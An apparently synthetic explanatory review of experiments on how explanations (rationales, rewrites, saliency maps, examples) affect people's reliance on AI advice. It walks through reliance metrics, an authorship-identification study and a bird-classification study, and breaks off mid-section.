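# Explanation conditions in human-AI studies: predictions alone, rationales, rewrites and their combinations

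## The conditions being compared and how reliance is measured

Research on human-AI decision-making studies how people make decisions when an AI system advises them but they have the final say. A radiologist may look at a scan beside a program's diagnosis, or a loan officer may see a program's forecast of whether an applicant will repay. The advice is sometimes wrong, so the person does best by following it in some cases and overruling it in others. Explanations could help with this, since someone who can see the grounds for a prediction might notice when they are bad, but the results have been disappointing. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people who saw an explanation accepted wrong predictions at least as often as people who saw the prediction alone,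 unless the researchers had forced them to think first. In their own experiments, in which people looked for the exit of a maze, they found exceptions.

### The basic experiment

Most of these studies share the same design. The researchers pick a task for which they know the right answers but the participants don't, such as judging whether a hotel review is genuine or identifying the species of bird in a photograph. An AI answers every item and gets some wrong. Each group of participants sees the same kind of item and the same AI's predictions, and the groups differ only in what accompanies a prediction.

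In the prediction-only condition, people see only the AI's answer. This is a better baseline than people working without AI, because people given both a prediction and an explanation differ from unaided people in two ways, and the comparison can't show which one influenced them. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, favour a stronger baseline in which people also see how confident the AI is. That seems right to me, because a confidence figure takes almost no effort to provide, and leaving it out makes the explanation look more useful than it is.

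The choice of task also matters. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues ask that a task have a real use and realistic inputs, and that people either need some effort to do it or do it badly. People have little reason to rely on advice about a question they can answer at a glance. Of 53 language datasets that explanation researchers use, 17 met these criteria.

Researchers also tend to include more AI errors than the system would normally make, because the cases of wrong advice are the informative ones. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy. It would have erred on about two of sixteen random reviews, so they chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Participants therefore received advice that was no better than chance, and they had little opportunity to discover this because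 the researchers gave no feedback during the main task. Results from such a set-up show how people treat advice of unknown quality, and people might well treat a tool they had used for months differently.

### One sentence, five forms of assistance

In this invented example of what the groups see, two people post on a neighbourhood forum. Author A has written, "The bus was late, so I walked; it took forty minutes." Author B has written, "Bus late again. Walked. Forty minutes!" The participant must decide which of them wrote a new sentence, "The shop was shut, so I went home; nobody had put up a sign." The AI's answer is author A.

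| Condition | What the participant sees with the new sentence |
|---|---|
| Prediction-only | "Author A." |
| Rationale | "Author A. The sentence joins two full clauses with a semicolon and gives a reason with 'so', as author A does. Author B writes in fragments." |
| Highlight | "Author A", with the word "so" and the semicolon coloured in |
| Rewrite | "Author A", then the sentence in A's style ("The shop was shut, so I went home; there was no sign.") and in B's style ("Shop shut. Went home. No sign!") |
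| Combined | "Author A", the rationale and both rewrites |

A rationale names the features that are supposed to support the answer. A highlight marks where those features are and leaves the reader to work out why they matter. The equivalent for an image is a saliency map, which colours the regions that weighed most in the prediction. A rewrite gives no reasons, so the reader has to notice that A's version barely changes the original while B's changes nearly everything. Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) expected readers to make that comparison in *Who's the Author?*, whose authorship experiment is the model for this example. Many papers call rationales and highlights "feature-based" explanations, and rewrites or similar past cases "example-based" ones.

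Now suppose that author B wrote the sentence, more carefully than usual. Every observation in the rationale is still true, since the sentence contains a semicolon and author A does use semicolons. Only the conclusion is false, so a participant who carefully checks the rationale against the text will find nothing wrong with it. The rewrites don't prevent this mistake either, because the sentence does resemble A's style.

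The combined condition gives the reader more material, all of it attached to the same answer. If a study also includes a prediction-only group and a group for each explanation alone, researchers can test whether the effects of the two explanations add up. Comparing only the combined and prediction-only groups cannot show this.

### Who sees which condition

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) used this design in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* so that participants' preferences between styles could not affect how hard they worked with each. Its weakness is that the groups contain different people. Bao and colleagues split 95 participants across four conditions, and in groups of about 24, a few unusually good or stubborn participants can shift the average.

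In a within-subjects design, every participant works under every condition, so researchers can compare each person with themselves. Differences in ability mostly cancel out, and the study needs fewer participants. But what people learn in one condition can carry over to the next. Someone who has read ten rationales about semicolons may keep looking for semicolons when the next prediction comes without a rationale. Shuffling the order of conditions spreads this carry-over among them but doesn't remove it.

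Many studies vary some factors between participants and others within them. In the authorship experiment, each participant saw one type of explanation, and everyone saw five correct and five incorrect AI predictions.

### One answer or two

The timing of the advice determines what researchers can measure. In a one-stage design, the participant sees the item and the AI's advice together and gives a single answer. In a two-stage design, the participant first answers alone, then sees the advice and may change the answer. Psychologists had long used the two-stage design to study advice between people, calling it the "judge-advisor system".

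When participants answer each item only once, the natural measure is overreliance in the broad sense, which Vasconcelos and colleagues define as how often people end with the AI's answer when it is wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues point out that some people may sincerely find the same wrong answer convincing without the AI's help. If a hundred participants receive wrong advice and forty end with the wrong answer, all forty might have chosen it anyway, or only ten might have, with the advice misleading thirty others who had been on the right track. A one-stage study records forty in both cases. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an adviser who talks a competent person into an error and one who fails to correct someone who was already wrong.

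A one-stage study can still compare conditions. Random assignment gives each group roughly the same share of people who would have erred alone, so a higher rate of wrong final answers in the rationale group than in the prediction-only group is fair evidence that the rationale did harm. The study can't show how many of the wrong answers came from the advice, or whether an explanation helped some people while misleading others.

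Asking for a first answer solves this problem but also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already worked through an item are mentally prepared and may cling to their first answer, and that earlier research suggests answering first can reduce overreliance. They suspect that answering first made people in their own experiment less likely to take good advice. Outside the laboratory, people often see the AI's answer before they form their own, so two-stage studies may well understate how readily people follow it.

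Most studies that measure reliance in detail nonetheless use two-stage designs. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such experiments, of which 20 used two-stage designs and four used one-stage designs, with some using both. This imbalance is partly due to their selection, since they excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

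### Counting reliance

The participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Raees and Papangelis describe how different researchers label these patterns. In the broad view, the label depends only on the advice and the final answer, while Schemmer and colleagues also consider the first answer.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Broad view | Schemmer and colleagues |
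|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
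| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four patterns in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If someone already agrees with the AI and keeps the same answer, an observer can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Schemmer and colleagues use "over-reliance" only when a person was right, received wrong advice and switched to it. Other researchers use it whenever a person's final answer is the AI's wrong answer. Below, "overreliance" has the broad meaning and "incorrect AI reliance" the narrow one.

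From the four patterns that remain, Schemmer and colleagues build two measures. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, concerns good advice:

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

For each case i, CAᵢ is 1 if the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and 0 otherwise. CAIRᵢ is 1 if, on top of that, the person switched to the right answer. RAIR is therefore the share of correctable errors that the person did correct. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, concerns bad advice:

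RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

Here IAᵢ is 1 if the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and CSRᵢ is 1 if the person also kept the right answer. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. One minus RSR is the rate of incorrect AI reliance among the cases where it could have occurred. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write the same two ratios as counts of the four patterns. Casolin and colleagues instead average the ratios by participant, and Bao and colleagues print formulas with different denominators.

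In a hypothetical example, one person completes ten two-choice trials with an AI that is right on five. The person's first answer is right on three of the five trials where the AI is right and three of the five where it is wrong, so the score before any advice is 6 out of 10.

On the five trials with good advice, the person starts with two errors and corrects one, so RAIR is 1/2 and four of the five final answers are right. On the five trials with bad advice, the person starts with three right answers and keeps two, so RSR is 2/3. The person's other two initial answers on these trials are wrong and match the AI's advice, so they don't change, and two of the five final answers are right. The final score is again 6 out of 10.

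The AI repaired one answer and spoiled another, so accuracy did not change. Someone who ignored the AI would also have finished with six correct answers, and had a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Someone who corrected both errors but gave up two of the three right answers would have finished with six as well, but with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 1/3. These three people use the AI very differently, and only the last would do much worse with an AI that erred more often.

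The same ten trials show how much the two meanings of overreliance can differ. On the five trials with wrong advice, the person ended with the AI's answer three times, so overreliance is 60%. Only one of those three was incorrect AI reliance. In the other two, the person had already answered incorrectly on their own.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also report two simpler measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, here 7 out of 10. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements where the person switched to the AI's answer, here 2 out of 5. Both measure how much people follow the AI but don't separate good switches from bad ones.

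RAIR and RSR each discard most of the data. The ten trials above left two cases for RAIR and three for RSR, so one changed answer would have moved RAIR by half its range. Both measures become stable only over many people, so small differences between small groups are unreliable.

The same masking occurs in real experiments. Schemmer and colleagues gave 100 people bare predictions about hotel reviews and gave 99 others the same predictions with highlighted words. RAIR was 29.6% with bare predictions and 38.9% with highlights, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while RSR was similar, at 71.9% and 69.5%. Final accuracy was 53.9% in one group and 56.3% in the other, which was not a statistically significant difference. A significant difference in accuracy appeared only when they compared each group's final answers with its own first answers. Accuracy fell by 1.6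 percentage points with bare predictions and rose by 2.5 points with highlights.

An overall gain can mislead because, if an AI is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with four conditions, therefore splits its results by whether the AI was right. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. Participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the analysis found no sign that explanations affected their responses to right and wrong advice differently.

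### Trust is something else

Questionnaires about trust are easier to run than two-stage experiments, and studies often report both. The questionnaires measure an attitude, the expectation that the AI will help when a person is uncertain and vulnerable, while the experiments measure reliance, the person's behaviour when given a piece of advice. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a recommendation that looks wrong.

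People's attitudes towards an AI are only loosely related to whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and belief correlated with the tendency to follow the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in following advice.

In the hotel-review experiment, highlights raised RAIR, but trust stayed about the same, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without them and 4.40 with them. Participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its good advice and more of its bad advice, so a higher trust score did not indicate better judgement. Raees and Papangelis similarly conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence measure how people perceive a system, and do not necessarily show whether they rely on it in the right cases.

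## Identifying an author: rationales, rewrites and both

Bao and colleagues found the clearest sign that two explanations can be worse than one. In their experiment, people who saw both a rationale and rewrites resisted wrong AI advice less often than people who saw only one of them or only the AI's answer. The experiment had four groups of about 24 people each and used explanations written by small language models, so it matters how the researchers made the materials and counted the answers.

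### The task

On each trial, participants read a "mystery post" and one writing sample from each of two candidate authors, one of whom had written the post. All three texts were on the same topic, so participants had to rely on style, such as punctuation, word choice and sentence structure.

Participants first chose an author without help and ticked the stylistic cues that had influenced them. Then they saw the AI's answer, with whatever explanation their condition included, and could change their choice. After ten trials they filled in a questionnaire about workload. Nobody told them which answers were right. Ticking cues before seeing any advice probably made people more attached to their first answers than they would be in ordinary use.

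The researchers recruited the 95 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 76 had at least a bachelor's degree and 91 said they spoke English very well. They were educated laypeople rather than the forensic linguists or plagiarism investigators who might use such a tool at work.

Bao and colleagues chose authorship identification because its answers are hard to check. They argue that most earlier work on overreliance used tasks in which a person can detect the AI's errors, or at least verify its answers. Anyone can test a proposed route through a maze by following it, but a reader who doubts that two paragraphs sound like the same person can only reread them.

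### The texts

The posts came from a competition in which computer programs had to find where a document changes author. Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2023*. To make the documents, the organisers collected comments from four Reddit forums, on world news, politics, history and legal advice. They split the comments into paragraphs and combined paragraphs from two to four people who had commented on the same post. In the "hard" version, every paragraph of a document has the same topic.

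Bao and colleagues searched the hard documents for three consecutive paragraphs in which two adjacent ones had the same author and the third had a different one. They used one of the two paragraphs by the same author as the mystery post, and the remaining two paragraphs as the candidates' samples. They drew 60 of these sets at random from about 8,600.

These texts contain few clues to their authors. Each candidate is represented by a single paragraph, and the organisers had removed links, common emojis, formatting and extra line breaks, which are probably the features a layperson would notice first. The programs in the competition also struggled. The best scored 0.98 on the easy documents and 0.82 on the hard ones, where 1 is perfect.

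Bao and colleagues checked the difficulty of their items with a style embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts in similar styles get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. The mystery post scored 0.488 on average with candidate A and 0.475 with candidate B, and they took this to mean that the task was balanced and similarly hard for both. But if the true author is A about half the time, the two averages will be nearly equal however easy the task is.

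The same figures suggest that the texts contain a usable signal. The two candidates, who are always different people, had a similarity score of 0.357 with each other. If the wrong candidate resembles the mystery post about that much, the true author must score about 0.61 to produce the observed averages.

### The rationales

For the rationales, Bao and colleagues used PromptAV, a set of instructions for a language model that Hung, Hu and colleagues (2023) published in *Who Wrote it and Why?*. Following these instructions, the model compares two texts on punctuation, special characters and capitals, abbreviations, writing style, idioms, tone, sentence structure and anything else that seems relevant. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that one person wrote both. Bao and colleagues gave the instructions to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model of modest size, and had it compare the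 mystery post with each candidate's sample. Participants read these comparisons as the rationale.

PromptAV's results were weak. Hung and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 pairs of film reviews, and in about half of the pairs the same person had written both reviews. Without worked examples, PromptAV was right 58.7% of the time, even though they had picked the cut-off score that gave the best result. They also noticed that it sometimes cited words that did not appear in the text.

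One of their published examples contains a subtler fault. The model's explanation was that one review had more "continuous capitalization" than the other, with a film title, *The Gun and The Cross*, as evidence. A reader who checked would find the capitals in that title but learn nothing about the author from them, because the second review also names a film with capitals in its title.

### The rewrites

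As in the forum example, participants saw the mystery post rewritten in each candidate's style. Rewriting it in the true author's style should change it less, so participants had to look for the version closer to the original.

Bao and colleagues produced the rewrites in two steps with Llama 3 8B, a still smaller model. The model first described the candidate's style from the sample, using nearly the same list of features as PromptAV. It then rewrote the mystery post to fit that description, without the candidate's own words, and was instructed to use only the description and keep the facts intact. Because the two explanations rely on nearly the same list, they are not independent views of the text, and a habit that isn't on the list is likely to be missing from both.

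One paragraph is very little text from which to imitate an author's style. The method that inspired these rewrites, from *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (2022), used 16 posts by the target author, which the paper already considered very little. A small model also has its own stylistic tendencies, which may change a post in ways that match neither candidate's style.

Bao and colleagues tested the rewrites with the same style embedding.

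| Text | Similarity to A's sample | Similarity to B's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery post | 0.488 | 0.475 |
| Rewrite in A's style | 0.647 | 0.433 |
| Rewrite in B's style | 0.499 | 0.566 |

Each rewrite is closer to its target than to the other candidate, so the method moves a text in the intended direction. It worked less well for B, because the rewrite in B's style was closer to B's sample than the original post was, but no further from A's.

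This check does not compare the rewrites with the mystery post, although participants were supposed to notice which rewrite changed the post less. The researchers expected the true author's version to need only minor changes, which is plausible, but they did not report how similar each rewrite was to the post or how often this happened.

### One answer from two judges

To settle on one AI answer per item for all four conditions, Bao and colleagues had the Qwen model judge each item twice. One judge received the three texts with the rationales, and the other received them with the rewrites. They kept an item only if both judges named the same author. (A caption in the paper suggests that the second judge also saw the rationales, though the printed prompt doesn't include them. If it did, the agreement between the judges means less.)

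The filter makes the comparison between conditions fair, because participants with rewrites and participants with a rationale saw the same prediction, and each explanation had led a language model to it. It also meant that the rationale and the rewrites in the combined condition always supported the same answer, even when that answer was wrong. Conflicting explanations might have put readers on guard, so people might react differently to a tool whose explanations sometimes disagree.

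The first judge, the model with rationales, named the right author on 34 of the 60 items (56.7%), where guessing would give 30. The second, the model with rewrites, was right on 40 (66.7%). The rewrites corrected six of the answers given with rationales and spoiled none, so the judges seem to have agreed on the other 54 items, 34 of them right and 20 wrong. If the researchers drew their trials from these 60 items, as seems likely, the filter removed the six on which the judges disagreed, which are the items where rewrites could have helped most.

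When the researchers asked the same Qwen model who wrote the post without having it compare features first, it was right 91.6% of the time. They knew this but accepted lower accuracy because a direct answer comes with no evidence to show participants. The rationales that participants read therefore came from a method that did little better than chance, and they do not describe how a good classifier reaches its answers.

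Models have also improved a great deal since. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current models a single text, with no list of candidates and no web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 conference, whose authorship had never been public. On recent public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or more. Accuracy depended heavily on how much of an author's writing the model had probably seen in training, so the result doesn't apply directly to two strangers on Reddit. Still, someone using an authorship tool today would get wrong answers far less often than the participants did, and could see a useful confidence figure beside each answer, which Bao and colleagues did not show.

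### What the participants did

No explanation improved overall accuracy. Between the first and second answers, accuracy rose modestly in all four conditions when the AI was right and fell in all four when it was wrong. Reliance scores differed more across the conditions than accuracy did.

| Condition | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 0.108 | 0.467 |
| Rationale | 0.142 | 0.492 |
| Rewrites | 0.125 | 0.542 |
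| Combined | 0.157 | 0.322 |

RAIR was low everywhere and a little higher with any explanation than without one. RSR fell steeply in the combined condition, where participants ended fewer than a third of the wrong-advice trials with a right answer they had held from the start. (One sentence in the paper attributes the score of 0.542 to the combined condition. The table and the rest of the discussion make clear that it belongs to the rewrites.)

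Bao and colleagues conclude that rewrites are a promising way to support appropriate reliance, and that showing rationales and rewrites together increases overreliance. As further evidence of overreliance, they report that participants' accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong fell significantly in the combined condition (t = −4.23, p = 0.0003).

Participants' confidence rose after they saw the advice in every condition, including the one with only a prediction, whether the advice was right or wrong (p < 0.01). It rose most in the two conditions that included a rationale.

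After each trial, participants said what had influenced them, and they could name more than one thing. Those who saw a rationale alone named it on about 68% of trials, and those who saw rewrites alone named them on about 56%. Those who saw both named the rationale on 58% of trials and the rewrites on 40%. They apparently relied more on the rationale, and used each explanation less than people who saw only that one. They said nothing had influenced them on 12% of trials, compared with 16% for people who saw a rationale alone and 19% for people who saw rewrites alone. These are self-reports, which are not always accurate, and Bao and colleagues rely on them rather heavily when they treat them as confirmation that the explanations caused the changes.

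The workload questionnaire was a reworded version of the NASA-TLX, a standard set of questions about how demanding a task feels. Mental burden did not rise in any condition, even when people had more to read, and both mental burden and time pressure fell most in the combined condition. People with a single explanation felt slightly more discouraged and slightly less successful. Bao and colleagues suspect that the combination gave people a false sense of security, while a single explanation left them more aware of the ambiguity. This pattern fits the reliance scores, but they report no significance tests for it, and feeling at ease with a task is weak evidence that someone has stopped thinking about it.

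### Which further explanations people wanted

Participants also ranked forms of help they had not seen: highlighted keywords, a similar post by the same kind of writer, a summary of writing style, a heatmap over the post, and no additional help. Bao and colleagues grouped participants by the kind of reliance they showed most often and compared the groups' rankings.

People who mostly switched to the AI's right answers favoured a similar post and a heatmap, and liked keywords least. Those who mostly kept their own right answers favoured keywords, a similar post and a style summary. Those who mostly switched to wrong answers favoured nearly every option, including no further explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their other preferences.

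From this Bao and colleagues conclude that people who rely well on AI have focused needs, while people who rely badly ask for help of every kind. Their table only partly supports this. Participants who mostly kept their own wrong answers favoured just two options, keywords and a style summary, so their needs were as focused as any other group's. Bao and colleagues also report that this group felt no need for further explanation, but the table shows "no additional explanation" as the option the group liked least. The study used ten trials to sort each person into one of four types and had fewer than a hundred people in total, so the rankings are best treated as suggestions for a later study.

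### What the scores count

The standard RAIR and RSR divide by the cases in which a person could have shown the behaviour, such as those where they started with a right answer and could have abandoned it. The formulas that Bao and colleagues print divide by all trials with right advice or all trials with wrong advice. The published scores fit the printed formulas, which suggests that the formulas are not a mistake in the write-up. With groups of 24, 23, 24 and 24 people, and five trials with right advice and five with wrong advice per person, all eight scores correspond to whole numbers of answers.

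| Condition | Errors corrected on right-advice trials | Right answers kept on wrong-advice trials |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 13 of 120 | 56 of 120 |
| Rationale | 17 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Rewrites | 15 of 120 | 65 of 120 |
| Combined | 18 of 115 | 37 of 115 |

The change of denominator lowers both scores. In the earlier example of ten trials, the person corrected one of two errors and kept two of three right answers, for a standard RAIR of 0.50 and RSR of 0.67. Under the printed formulas, the same person's RAIR is 1/5, or 0.20, and their RSR is 2/5, or 0.40. The study's low RAIR figures are therefore less bad than they look, because most participants who failed to correct an error on a given trial may not have made one.

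The printed formula also makes the scores depend on how many first answers were right. Suppose one person starts with four right answers on the five trials with wrong advice and gives up two of them, while another starts with two and keeps both. The second person resisted the wrong advice better, and their standard RSR is 1.00, compared with 0.50 for the first. By the printed formula, both score 0.40. A group could get a low RSR because its members gave up right answers after seeing the AI's advice, or because they had fewer right answers to begin with.

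A difference in first answers could explain the combined condition's result, but it would have to be large. Chance differences are likely in groups this small. Explanations could also affect first answers, because from the second trial onwards participants have already read some and may have picked up bad habits from them. If the prediction-only group started out right on 60% of the wrong-advice trials, it had 72 right answers and kept 56, a standard RSR of 0.78. For the combined group to match that, its 37 kept answers would have to come from only about 48 right ones. Its members would then have started out right 41% of the time, well below the other group and below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

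That is possible, since the filter selected items whose evidence had misled the AI, and the same evidence may mislead people, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation. The t-test concerns the change from each person's first answer to the second, so it doesn't have this problem. Bao and colleagues also report that people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one most often in the combined condition.

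The printed RSR is still useful because it comes close to measuring overreliance in the broad sense. People who start with the wrong answer rarely change it when the AI agrees with them. Nearly everyone who ends a wrong-advice trial with the right answer must therefore have started with it, so one minus the printed RSR is roughly the share of these trials that ended with the AI's wrong answer. That share was about 68% in the combined condition, 53% with the prediction alone, 51% with a rationale and 46% with rewrites. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, as it would in a one-stage study. The scores support the claim that people who saw both explanations ended up with the AI's wrong answers most often, but they are less direct evidence that the explanations led them to abandon right answers.

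### How much could be chance

The t-test appears to show that accuracy in the combined condition fell after wrong advice, not that it fell further than in other conditions. A t of −4.23 goes with a p of 0.0003 if the test involves only the 23 people in the combined group. If the test had compared that group with another, the p-value would have been about 0.0001.

Accuracy on trials with wrong advice fell in every condition, as was almost bound to happen. With two possible authors, wrong advice can hardly improve anyone's answers, so accuracy falls as soon as a few people follow it. A significant fall in one group and smaller falls in the others don't show that the groups differ, which requires testing the difference directly.

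The paper's table of reliance scores has no confidence intervals, but the counts are enough to estimate them roughly. The middle column below treats every trial as independent, which makes its intervals too narrow, because each person gave five answers and some people are more stubborn than others. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same person, which widens each interval by about a third. The true correlation is unknown.

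| Difference in RSR, in percentage points | 95% interval, independent trials | 95% interval, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined below prediction-only: 14.5 | 2 to 27 | −2 to 31 |
| Combined below rationale: 17.0 | 5 to 29 | 0 to 34 |
| Combined below rewrites: 22.0 | 10 to 34 | 5 to 39 |
| Rewrites above prediction-only: 7.5 | −5 to 20 | −9 to 24 |
| Rationale above prediction-only: 2.5 | −10 to 15 | −14 to 19 |

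There is fairly good evidence that the combination did worse than rewrites alone, though this is the largest gap among six possible pairs, and the largest of several gaps tends to overstate the real difference. The evidence that it did worse than a bare prediction is weaker, because a correlation of only 0.1 would be enough for the interval for that gap to reach zero. The combination did worse in all three comparisons, which adds some support, but they share the same 23 people, and a few very trusting people in that group would widen all three gaps.

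The evidence that rewrites help is much weaker. Their advantage over the prediction alone is nine answers out of 120, and the data are compatible with no benefit or with some harm. The differences in RAIR are also uncertain, since the best and worst conditions are only five corrected answers apart. The experiment doesn't show that rewrites helped anyone resist wrong advice, though Bao and colleagues are right to call them promising.

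Whether the combination does harm overall depends on how often the AI errs. Compared with the prediction-only group, the combined group corrected about 5 more errors per hundred trials with right advice and kept about 14 fewer right answers per hundred trials with wrong advice. If those differences were real and the groups started out equally good, the gains and losses would cancel out for an AI that was right three times in four. With a more accurate AI, people might do better with both explanations than with neither. The gain in RAIR is too uncertain for a forecast, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the AI being wrong in half the trials. The same Qwen model, asked directly, would have been right well over three times in four.

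### Other explanations of authorship

Other researchers have tried quite different explanations on the same problem and have also had trouble with wrong predictions. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) used a more accurate kind of model, which places authors with similar habits close together on a sort of map. They grouped neighbouring authors, had a language model describe each group's shared style, and explained a new document by the descriptions of the groups nearest to it. Four hired readers then had to say which of three documents had the same author as another given document.

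The summary of that paper gives an average accuracy gain of about 20%, but this gain, from 57% to 77%, covers only the documents on which the model was right. It leaves out the model's errors, the cases in which an explanation ought to be useful. On the fifth of documents where the model was wrong, the readers failed to find the true author with or without the explanations. Their scores can't show whether the descriptions misled them or merely failed to help, and a study of four people and 40 documents supports few further conclusions.

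The follow-up, IXAM (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), lets people explore the map themselves. A user sees the mystery author and three candidates as points among other authors, zooms in on a region, asks which stylistic features the authors there share, and has the program highlight those features in the texts. The user is no longer limited to one fixed rationale and can look for evidence for and against the prediction.

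Three graduate students who knew the field tried IXAM and the older, fixed explanations on five tasks each, and judged whether the model's prediction was right. With IXAM, one student became more accurate, one became less accurate, and one stayed the same. When the model was wrong, their confidence on a five-point scale was 5, 3 and 5 with the fixed explanations, and 3, 3 and 3.5 with IXAM. When the model was right, their confidence with IXAM was close to the maximum. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, saw confidence rise whether or not the model was right. A proper trial of IXAM would be worth running, because each figure for wrong predictions comes from only two tasks, and all three students used IXAM second, after one of its developers had demonstrated it.

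*CAVE* (2024) addresses a different weakness, inconsistency, by generating written explanations in a fixed structure that software can check. This check would catch a rationale that lists five differences between two texts and then concludes that one person wrote both. A rationale like the one in the forum example would still pass, because it was accurate and consistent even though it supported the wrong author.

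The largest experiment in this area, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), asked 1,277 people whether a human or an AI had written a text. The texts were short Reddit posts and AI imitations of them. The explanation was a short list of things to look for, and participants never saw an AI answer. People were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone and 51.2% with ordinary explanations from a language model.

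Part of the reason is that stylistic observations can easily support either answer. One AI-written post contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could accurately point to its informal, emotional wording, which suggests a person, or to its neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine. The ordinary explanations tended to pick out human-sounding features whether a person or an AI had written the text, so readers did somewhat better on human posts and no better on AI ones.

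The explanations did contain useful information. In an earlier round, Shu and colleagues gave a language model the same explanations as people, and it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI text. Whatever the cause, the gap is a warning for any study that uses a language model to vet its explanations, as the authorship experiment did with its agreement filter. Evidence that leads a model to a certain answer may have little effect on a person, or a different effect.

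Shu and colleagues then trained a model to write for human readers. They used about 21,000 human judgements they had collected to train a second program to predict how people would respond to a given text and explanation. They rewarded the writing model whenever this program predicted that readers would reach the right answer. People who read the resulting explanations were right 63.8% of the time, and for the first time they did clearly better than chance on AI-written posts, at 60.8%. A similar procedure raised accuracy at guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress from 50.7% to 61.7%. So written explanations of style can help laypeople judge a text if they are designed around the judgements people make. Since these readers never saw an AI's answer, the experiment doesn't show whether such explanations would also help them reject a wrong one.

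## Classifying birds: features, examples and both

Casolin and colleagues had run a similar comparison before the authorship experiment, using photographs of birds and almost three times as many participants. Again, people who saw both features and examples kept the fewest right answers when the AI was wrong, but the difference between them and people who saw only examples could have been due to chance.

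### The photographs and the explanations

On each of 12 trials, participants used reference pictures to name the species of a bird in a photograph, before and after seeing the AI's advice. Some photographs were clear, and others showed the bird in shadow or were badly pixelated. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 trials, about as often as people in the pilot studies, and participants knew it was roughly as accurate as an average person. About half of the 274 participants were psychology students meeting a course requirement. The rest came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, or volunteered on campus.

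The feature condition used saliency maps made with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. Suppose a model gives a species a probability of 0.2 when the picture is hidden, 0.5 when only the beak is visible, 0.4 when only the wing is, and 0.9 when both are. Revealing the beak adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after the wing, so its average contribution is 0.4. The same calculation gives the wing 0.3, and the two contributions add up to the full rise of 0.7. A photograph has too many pixels to try every order, so Casolin and colleagues used a version of SHAP that estimates the contributions from the model's internal workings.

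In the example condition, participants saw two photographs from the AI's training data that were similar to the one they had to classify. The AI turns every image into a long list of numbers before it chooses a species. A program called ExMatchina compares these lists by cosine similarity, as Bao and colleagues did with writing styles, and returns the closest matches. The two photographs carried no species names. On ten of the twelve trials, both showed the species that the AI had named, and on the other two, only one did. Wrong advice therefore usually came with two photographs of the wrong species.

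In the combined condition, Casolin and colleagues applied SHAP to the example photographs instead of simply showing the two explanations side by side, so participants saw similar birds with the influential regions marked. In the authorship experiment, by contrast, the combined group received the same rationale and rewrites as the other groups. A difference between the combined condition and the others in the bird study could therefore come from having more to look at, or from something particular to marked examples.

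The researchers wanted all three explanations to contain the same information, and argued that they did, because SHAP marked much the same features on the neighbours as on the original photograph. This shows that the AI used similar evidence for each image, but not that people can learn the same things from each explanation. A second photograph may show plumage that is hidden in the first, which a saliency map of the first cannot reveal.

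### Averaging by participant

Schemmer and colleagues calculate RAIR and RSR by pooling every participant's trials. Casolin and colleagues instead calculated a score for each person and averaged the scores, because pooling gives more weight to people who make more initial mistakes.

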